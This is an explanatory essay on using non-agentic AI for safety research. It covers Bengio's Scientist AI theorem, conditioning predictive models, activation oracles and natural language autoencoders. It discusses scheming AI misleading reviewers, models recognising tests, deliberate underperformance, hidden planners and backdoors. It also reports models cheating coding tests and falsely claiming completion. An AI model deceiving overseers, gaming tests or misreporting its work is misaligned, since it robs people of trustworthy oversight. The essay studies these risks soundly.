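For some research questions, the system's answer can change what the correct answer is. Suppose a funder asks whether a new line of interpretability research will succeed. If the system says 10%, nobody funds the work and the chance really is 10%. If it says 60%, good researchers join and the chance rises to 60%. Either forecast becomes correct once people hear it. The 2026 paper would have the scaffold choose between such forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if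 nobody saw the answer, which removes the ambiguity but may be less useful to the funder.

### What exists so far

The 2026 pipeline is mostly a specification.

| Part | What it does | What the 2026 paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Separates claims from factual observations | Requirements for the records, but no complete algorithm |
| Predictor | Estimates the probability that a statement is true | A mathematical target and rules for training, but no trained model |
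| Explainer | Proposes unobserved statements that could explain the data | A definition, and the rule that it must consider whether a claim is true |
| Scaffold and guardrail | Decide what to ask and which answers to release | A formula for withholding answers, and a requirement for explicit, audited rules |

Contextualization may be the hardest part to build, because the rest of the pipeline depends on it. It requires software that can process an enormous amount of text and reliably separate what was measured from what was only claimed. Safety papers often mix the two in one sentence, as in "the probe detected deception in 94% of cases". The 94% may be a measurement, but it is an interpretation that the probe detected deception rather than something correlated with it.

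Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work. The paper's main result, a theorem about how rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor, is about safety and does not show that the system would be good at research. Their arguments for the Predictor's accuracy assume that data and computing power keep growing, and they have not worked out how large the errors would be with the amounts available to a real project.

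They also require developers to train the Predictor from scratch, because existing language models have learned from text that mixes claims with facts. But they think experiments with an adapted language model could provide some evidence for the approach. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a rough early version was "exactly the plan", though the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to it. He wanted to show on a small scale that the method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

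LawZero's *Research*, the organisation's list of its work, included no such result in late November 2026. It listed the 2025 paper, the non-technical overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and one experiment on existing language models. In that experiment, the researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This is useful safety research, but it was done by people rather than an AI, and it tested ordinary language models rather than the Scientist AI design.

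LawZero has been gathering resources to build such an AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. When Canada and Germany announced their funding in September, LawZero (2026) still described the system as in development. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

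The first product will be a guardrail, so a successful demonstration may provide little evidence that a non-agentic AI can do research. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A research helper would need to know much more about how AI systems work, so it may not have this advantage.

### Asking what future researchers would write

Another way to get research from a system without goals requires no new kind of training. A language model trained only to predict text can continue any document, so a user could give it the title page of an alignment paper dated 2040, with a note that the paper solved a major problem, and let it predict the rest. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). "Conditioning" means giving the model information, such as the date and the note, that its prediction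 must fit.

The model can't look up the future, so it would have to work out what a successful paper might contain. A weak model would produce something that only resembles a breakthrough. A very capable model might produce a real one, but with such a model, deception becomes a serious problem. AI systems may be writing alignment papers by 2040, so the model may predict what an AI would write. If it predicts that this AI would be scheming, its most accurate output could be a paper designed to mislead readers, even though the model has no goal of its own.

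Asking the model for better research makes it more likely to predict a paper written by an AI. Suppose the model predicts that AI will write 10% of alignment papers in 2040, and that one in ten AI papers but only one in 1,000 human papers will contain a breakthrough. Out of 10,000 papers, AI would then write 100 with breakthroughs and people would write nine. If a user asked for a breakthrough, the model would predict an AI's paper about 92% of the time.

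Hubinger and colleagues discuss addressing this problem by describing a world in which advanced AI is less likely, such as one set at an earlier date. If AI wrote only 1% of the papers and the other figures stayed the same, AI's share of breakthroughs would fall to about half. But an earlier date also gives the imagined researchers less time to make progress. Putting a human name on the title page wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI could write under that name.

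With Scientist AI, a researcher would ask whether method M stops deception, not what a future paper would say about it. If the training data included an AI's paper in favour of M, the Predictor should treat it as a claim by that source and consider why the source might have made it. This protection applies only if contextualization works and the user asks about facts. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Predictor could, in principle, reproduce a language model's next-word predictions, so a user could still ask it for a paper from 2040 and face the same risk.

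Someone also has to think of method M before an AI can judge it by estimating a probability, whereas predicting a whole paper at least produces new ideas. To supply the ideas, the overview listed by LawZero proposes pairing a generator with a neutral estimator that judges what the generator produces. In safety research, the estimator would often have to judge fuzzy claims.

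## Is safety research from a non-agent easier to trust?

Researchers often can't check an AI system's judgment of a fuzzy claim, so they have to trust the system. Bengio thinks today's agents don't deserve that trust, especially on how to build the next agent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he called letting untrusted AI design its successors "the most crazy, dangerous bet" and asked AI companies not to do it.

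His reason is that an agent with a hidden goal may mislead the people who rely on its work. For example, it could deliberately ignore a flaw in the next model, and it may behave well in safety tests because it recognises them. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which AI models deliberately underperformed in research tests. Wiblin expects companies to automate their research anyway and to reassure people that the AI monitored itself and found nothing wrong.

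A system without goals would have no motive to mislead anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that developers could build such a system with only a tiny chance of accidentally producing a dangerous one. Their argument covers the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates whether statements are true.

### Training that ignores consequences

Developers can accidentally give a system a goal if they reward accuracy in the wrong way. For example, a funder might ask whether a line of research will succeed, when a forecast of either 10% or 60% would become correct once people heard it. If the developers wait for the outcome and penalise the system by the square of its error, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. Training would therefore favour the 10% forecast, which makes the research likely to fail, because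 the outcome is then easier to predict. Over many forecasts, the system could learn to make the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence-invariance. Training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. Developers fix the data in advance and train the Predictor to explain it. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and training can penalise forecasts that don't fit the evidence. If people later see what an answer led to, they can add that to a future version's training data as an ordinary record.

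The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and were equally probable beforehand, swapping them and changing the Predictor's answers to match must leave its training score the same. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A system that chose its forecasts to get the number to +10 would forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10. But up and down are symmetric, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 75% at +5 must forecast 25% at −5, and any tendency to push the number towards +10 is matched by an equal tendency to push it towards −10.

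Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this protection. A Predictor could still hold the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, since a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors. And it would be hard to confirm from a system's answers alone that its developer had followed the rule, so outsiders would need to inspect the training or trust the developer.

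### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training could produce a manipulative Predictor by chance even if it never rewards manipulation. Bengio argues that manipulation takes many coordinated steps, and very few predictors would get them all right. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to playing Go at random. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

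The 2026 paper gives a similar example, in which a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies to let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. If 1% of comparable predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny result comes almost entirely from assuming independence. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it approve everything, at least one in a million would be dangerous, however many replies the harm required.

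The theorem compares predictors that are about equally accurate. A predictor's loss measures how far its answers are from the honest probabilities, meaning those that the data and the prior support. Bengio and colleagues group predictors with similar losses into bands, and prove that at any point in training

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the Predictor is dangerous at any given point in training would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the chance could be as high as 100%.

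A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. The proof is short because the hard part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because harm requires so much coordination, and C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. They suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. The search could refute their claim that R is small by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

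### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem measures danger by the honest probabilities, which can differ from what would really happen. If the data contain too little evidence about a hazard, an honest Predictor may underestimate it and still count as safe. The data and the prior must also be neutral, because someone could choose them so that even honest answers led to harm. And the guardrail has to work over a whole deployment, because a thousand answers that each add an acceptable risk might together add far too much.

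The same paper gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest probabilities, so it becomes as safe as they are. This argument doesn't depend on C or R, but it applies only in the limit, and real projects have to stop earlier.

Bengio and colleagues' formal case does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious queries, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

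The theorem's most important exclusion for a research helper is honest mistakes. It covers harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones. If a company released a model because the Predictor gave a 98% probability that it wasn't scheming, a single honest mistake could be enough to cause a disaster.

According to the paper's separate argument about accuracy, which is more relevant here, a Predictor with enough training should extremely rarely give confident answers that the evidence doesn't support. For example, it would almost never give a probability above 95% when the evidence supported a figure below 90%. Bengio described this as one-sided honesty, because people could trust a confident answer, but the system might answer "unknown" even when it could have worked out the truth. For questions without a certain answer, such as whether an action will cause harm, he would ask whether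 the probability lies in a given range, such as 90% to 95%, because that question has a definite answer.

One-sided honesty suits a guardrail, which can block anything it is unsure about. It is less useful to a safety researcher, who can't tell from an answer of "unknown" whether a model is scheming. The guarantee also allows the Predictor to be overconfident on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues compare these questions to experiments that overturn an established theory by testing it in unexplored conditions, and safety researchers often ask about such conditions.

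### Can honest answers still steer people?

An honest forecast can change what people do. Two different forecasts would come true for the funder's question, but for some questions none would. Suppose developers ask how likely reviewers are to find a serious flaw in a safety report. If the forecast is above 50%, the developers will rewrite the report, which lowers the chance to 10%. Otherwise they will leave it alone, and the chance will be 80%. Any forecast the developers hear will therefore be wrong.

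If no forecast would be accurate once released, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the one that comes closest. In this example, that is 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. If several forecasts would be accurate, the scaffold can choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Training never rewards the Predictor for the result, and people can audit the scaffold's rules, but whoever writes those rules gains some influence. For example, a rule for choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts about research would partly determine which research gets funded.

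People can also let the effects of a model's answers influence its training without noticing. Suppose a laboratory tries three versions of a Predictor and keeps the one whose suggestions its researchers liked best. Nobody rewarded the network for pleasing people, but the laboratory selected a version by the effects of its answers, which consequence-invariance forbids. It could safely have chosen the version that best fitted a fixed set of past data. Companies may find this rule hard to follow, because they normally drop products that customers dislike.

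Even without such selection, an honest answer can be dangerous if people act on it. Some critics object that the best answer to "How can we cure cancer?" might be a plan that involves building a powerful agent. The guardrail should withhold such a plan if it predicts serious harm, but it checks only for the harms its designers specified. Bengio and colleagues call choosing those harms a very difficult question and don't try to resolve it.

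### Could a goal hide inside the system?

To predict people and AI systems well, a Predictor has to learn theories about agents. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best predictive model is probably itself a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. It argues that consequentialist reasoning is more general than simple rules of thumb, so a model that uses it may fit the data better. A commenter objected that the post's examples start with an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas in practice developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate.

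Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent without being one. Suppose the best explanation of some data is that a hidden AI falsified part of it. An honest Predictor would then expect more harm from that AI, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Researchers could also discover the hidden AI by asking the Predictor to explain the data.

A harder case is a planner that emerges in the network's own weights, gives plausible explanations, and underestimates harm when it matters. Asking for explanations may not expose it, because a network can contain knowledge that it can't put into words. Getting a model to report such knowledge is called eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk), and Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Bengio also couldn't rule out that the statements in the system's explanations would drift from their ordinary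 meaning. He suggested checking them against how a normal language model uses the same words.

Bengio and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a hidden planner is unlikely, because it would have to make many coordinated errors and few predictors do. But a planner is a single flaw that could cause thousands of coordinated errors at once. If planning also helped the network to predict, training might favour planners without ever rewarding them for consequences, and C could be large. They allow for such accidental correlations but expect them to be limited. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on how real networks learn, and they haven't tested that.

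### Can anyone build it in time?

Wiblin reports that critics also doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. They worry that it will arrive too late, because the most advanced models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero would need billions of dollars to train a system of that size. Bengio thinks his design might be more capable than current models as well as more honest. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in it if that were true. Bengio answered that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing work, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

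Other critics argue that a system can't learn about cause and effect unless it acts. For example, if models trained on more code are also more deceptive, the code may be the cause, or both may come from something else, such as the models' size. In Bengio's research cycle, the system doesn't have to act, because people run the experiments that could settle this and add the results to the data. The system can also use background knowledge, such as the fact that causes come before their effects. But it still depends on people to run the right experiments.

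Until someone builds a Scientist AI, a researcher who wants a non-agentic helper has to use an ordinary language model as an oracle. The theorem doesn't apply to that model because the model's training doesn't meet the theorem's requirements.

### Errors that need no motive

Reviewers may miss errors in a helper's research even if the helper has no hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues warn of the same problem with research by agents. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess the next by estimating the probability that the new agent isn't scheming.

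They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain are mostly the ones people don't notice.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent may make errors that no person would. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
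- **Correlated research.** Copies of an agent share the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same errors.
- **Research volume.** Agents can produce so many findings that reviewers struggle to see how they depend on one another.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** The solution for a superintelligent system may rely on concepts that people don't have.

A made-up example shows the effect of optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. Training then removes every kind of error they caught, leaving 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers would catch only 9 of those 26, or 35%. The work has improved, since 17 errors now get past reviewers instead of 26. But reviewers who still assume they catch about three-quarters of all errors would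 infer from the 9 they found that only 3 were left.

Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People could catch this behaviour because success on the tasks was clearly defined. The models were doing the kind of work that companies give to agents, so we can't infer from these results how often a Scientist AI would make false claims.

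### Five findings or one?

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every finding in it is correct. Suppose a company gives its new system a 50% chance of being safe, then obtains five favourable findings, each three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, the odds of safety rise from 1:1 to 243:1 (3⁵), which leaves a 0.4% chance that the system is unsafe. If all five repeat one finding, the odds rise only to 3:1, which leaves a 25% chance.

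In practice, the company won't know how much the findings overlap. Suppose a safe system has a 90% chance of producing each favourable finding, and an unsafe one has a 30% chance. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that all five findings are really one finding, it should be about 95% confident that the system is safe. The remaining risk that the system is unsafe is 12 times as high as it would be if the company knew the findings were independent.

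More findings can make this worse. If the company starts with the same 10% suspicion and all 20 findings are favourable, it should be only about 87% confident. A safe system would produce 20 independent favourable findings just 12% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the findings are not independent.

Overlap can also appear suddenly. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a model learns to manipulate its own training, and every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. They suggest borrowing methods from other safety-critical fields, such as diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. A company could also rely on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, people would have to trust its choice.

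### Which of these problems would a non-agent avoid?

Bowkis and colleagues wrote about agents, so applying their reasons to a Scientist AI takes some extrapolation.

| Reason | What would a non-agent change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Removes it, if developers follow Bengio's training rule | Nobody trains or selects the system for approval |
| Alien mistakes | Leaves it | The system is still a neural network that doesn't think like a person |
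| Correlated research | Leaves it | Every answer comes from the same weights and data |
| Research volume | Reduces it | People run the experiments, so findings arrive more slowly |
| Arguments people can't follow | Reduces it | The system explains its answers in ordinary language, though an explanation could still be too long or difficult to check |

Taking away a system's ability to act would not be enough, because the training rule is what removes the optimisation pressure. A chat assistant that only answers questions may still have become good at sounding right, because it has usually learned from human ratings. A Scientist AI might even make more mistakes unlike human ones, because it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The extra safety from producing less research comes directly from working more slowly. For arguments that people can't follow, a machine-checked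 proof would help more than a better explanation, but few questions about alignment have such a proof.

A Predictor would also inherit the flaws of the tests it learns from. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to recognise honesty, but they warn that this training can be no better than the tests. If a model can pass the tests by sounding sincere, the AI could predict every result correctly and still be unable to tell which models are honest.

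A Predictor could help a company notice overlap between its five findings, but the Predictor's own answers would overlap too. If the company asked one Predictor in five different ways whether its new system was safe, five reassuring answers would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. An answer from a Predictor that another team had trained on different data would add more, although both Predictors would probably have learned from much of the same safety research.

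## What can question-answering AI do for interpretability?

Behaviour alone may not show whether a model values avoiding harm or only recognises safety tests, so interpretability researchers look for the difference inside the model. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, one of the first to study the internals of neural networks systematically, described the field's question as "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??"

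When a language model reads text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces one of these numbers, and it "fires" when the number is high. To find out what a neuron responds to, a person can read the passages that make it fire most strongly and look for what they have in common. GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons. Labelling them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than 25 years of full-time work.

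### Labelling neurons automatically

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4. Their method works as follows:

1. A program runs text through GPT-2 and collects passages that make the neuron fire.
2. GPT-4 reads these passages, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
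3. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score.

One of GPT-4's explanations was that a neuron fires for movies, characters and entertainment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. To illustrate scoring, a made-up neuron could be tested on the sentence "The actor liked the film". The score would be the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those predicted from the explanation, with 1 being a perfect match.

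| | The | actor | liked | the | film | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "words about cinema" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "people's jobs" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

GPT-4 answers one question at a time in this setup, and ordinary code runs the steps in a fixed order, so the system is much closer to an oracle than to an agent.

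The results were mostly poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation. But labelling neurons quickly does little for a_s if most of the labels are bad.

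Even a high score only shows what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the method would give it the same label either way.

Neurons are also awkward to label, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore largely turned to sparse autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers can label features with the same four steps, but a production model has millions of features.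 *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to take in the feature itself and write the label, without any example passages. The trained model also works on features that were not in its training data.

### Asking about activations directly

Even with a good label for every feature, a researcher would have to work out what thousands of features mean together. She can instead ask an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary English.

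Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The user's prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software takes an activation v from the model under study, scales it to the same length as the oracle's own activation h, and adds it:

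h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million questions with known answers. Most were about the words just before or after an activation, and some were about the model's instructions or the text it was reading. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models whose secrets the researchers knew. In the game Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps, while the oracle answered a single question. But simple methods that don't look inside the model also work quite well. For example, when researchers start a sentence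 with "The secret is", the model sometimes finishes it with the secret. Oracles matched or beat the best of these simple methods on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

Oracles have done much worse on more realistic problems. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them on reasoning models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) and found 49.4% of the answers too vague to be useful. Others were specific but wrong. For example, when a model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

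Correct answers can be misleading too. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, when anyone could get the same answer by reading the text. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. To test for it, they gave a model puzzles with a key fact missing, then spliced in wording from its attempts at the complete puzzles. The oracle then received activations for the same words as in the complete puzzles, but from a model in a different situation. Its answers should have changed if it were reading the model's state, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

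They found little signal on sycophancy either, where a model changes its answer to please the user. The oracle's best score was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier scored 0.77 on the same activations, but that score is inflated because they tested it on its own training examples.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sycophancy result largely to measurement. Some oracles answer "No" to almost everything, but with less confidence when the right answer is "Yes". On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, yet ranking its answers by confidence gave a score of 0.83. Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also used a score based on ranking.

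Bauer and colleagues trained a better oracle, mainly by writing questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text. It still often makes things up, but users can filter out many of its guesses by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. In a version of the Taboo test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the researcher would get 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. This is much like Bengio's one-sided honesty, and probably a good tradeoff for a safety researcher. But the filter only removes errors that vary between attempts, so a mistake the oracle makes every time would pass.

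*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. A post about the study reports that when a model hides a word, an oracle built from that model very rarely recovers it, so an oracle may hide the same things as the model it came from. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by building their oracles from the original models, which had not yet been trained to keep secrets. A company that suspects its own model may have no such copy. It could use an unrelated model instead, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), where one model explains activations from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families.

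### Translating activations into English

To use an oracle, a researcher has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The developers train the two together to reduce the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, and measure success as

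1 − (average error of the reconstructor) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, which means the text carries enough information to remove 60–80% of the error. This training doesn't require anyone to supply correct explanations, which is useful because nobody knows them.

The verbalizer describes one activation at a time and can't act, so in use it is close to a tool AI. Its training is further from Bengio's design, because it learns by reinforcement and its reward depends on what the reconstructor does with its text. It therefore learns to write whatever has the desired effect on its reader, even though that reader is a network and not a person.

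Anthropic's researchers used the method to work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The AI's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

The method can also provide evidence about whether models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never said it suspected a test.

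Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find a motive planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent found the motive 12–15% of the time when it had the verbalizer's explanations but not the model's training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. This shows how useful the explanations are to an agent, not how well a non-agentic system could run an audit. The verbalizer began as a copy of the deceptive model, so a tool built from a suspect model can sometimes reveal what that model hides.

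An audit that succeeds 13% of the time can still be useful, because a company can repeat it. If ten audits were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one found the motive. In practice the chance would be lower because the audits would share some errors, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Reading the explanations takes a lot of work. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation. Researchers have to sample explanations from a few places or have another model summarise the output, which adds another possible source of error.

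### When a fluent explanation is false

The verbalizer often invents details. When Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but can't check claims about what the model plans or believes in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims are more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. They also found that the rate of false claims about the text barely changed during training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

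Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can be false even when an activation can be accurately rebuilt from it. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can provide that. In the same way, "the man with the red umbrella" can lead you to the right person even if the umbrella belongs to someone else.

Denamganaï (2026) tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft that covers one publicly available autoencoder, by using the reconstructor to judge which text fitted an activation better. The verbalizer's explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance, so the true rate could be 50%. The judge could also compare each text with the real activation,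 which a human reader can't do.

Researchers have three main ways to test an explanation:

- **Prediction on new inputs.** The 2023 scoring method already works this way, but the new inputs have to differ from the old ones. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "director", and all the example passages are film reviews. The explanation "the word 'director' in writing about films" would predict the neuron perfectly on more film reviews and fail on company reports.
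- **Intervention.** Researchers change the model's internal state and check whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a Texas feature fired before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in a California feature, it answered "Sacramento".
- **Planted behaviour.** Researchers train a model to have a secret and see whether the tool finds it, as in Taboo and the chocolate audit.

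Intervention is probably the most convincing of these, because it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of the rabbit rhyme to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they asked for an odd number while a note in the prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and pushed the model the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the push may work like an extra instruction. The experiment shows that the internal state affects the choice, but the state could be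 a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer.

Planting a behaviour in a model lets researchers check the tools' answers, but these tests may overstate how well the tools work. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles easily detect a small artificial push to a model's activations before it affects the model's output. Training a model to keep one secret may produce a change that is similarly easy to detect. A motive that emerged over long and varied training might be much harder to find.

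A simpler check is to run the oracle without activations. When Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers were as good as or better than those it gave with activations, so they probably came from information the oracle already had. In the ICML version of their study, they recommend making this check standard.

None of these tests yet separates a model that holds a value from one that recognises when it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the explanations tended to mention tests less often. When they strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for "this is a test", the explanations moved in the expected direction. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that only registers artificial wording would produce the same results.

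### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

All these tools help people check a model. A more ambitious idea, microscope AI, is to use interpretability to learn about the world from the model. Evan Hubinger attributed the idea to Olah in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but stressed that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah credited the name to Nick Cammarata, who later worked on OpenAI's neuron study.

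Suppose a model trained on thousands of past experiments can predict which training methods make AI systems deceptive. With microscope AI, researchers would look inside the model for the pattern behind its predictions, then test that pattern and use it themselves, instead of letting the model design the next system. The model would never act, and researchers wouldn't have to rely on what it told them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might describe a model's activation honestly even if the model itself would lie, though they haven't shown this.

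To replace agents, microscope AI would need much better tools. A theory of deception with one false claim in it could be worthless, and Denamganaï's judge could barely detect a lone false claim. Researchers would also need to see how the model reaches its predictions. Natural language autoencoders describe what one layer contains at one moment, but not the procedure the model follows.

People would also have to understand the findings. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word. A model may also be unable to put some of its knowledge into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may not be able to name the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

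Microscope AI can also reveal only what the model has learned from past experiments. When the existing data don't settle a question, an agent can run a new experiment.

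## What can proof-writing AI do for verification?

Logic alone can settle some questions about software. For example, a proof can show that a program never lets anyone log in without the right password, which tests can't show because nobody can try every possible input. Formal verification means proving such facts in a form that a computer can check.

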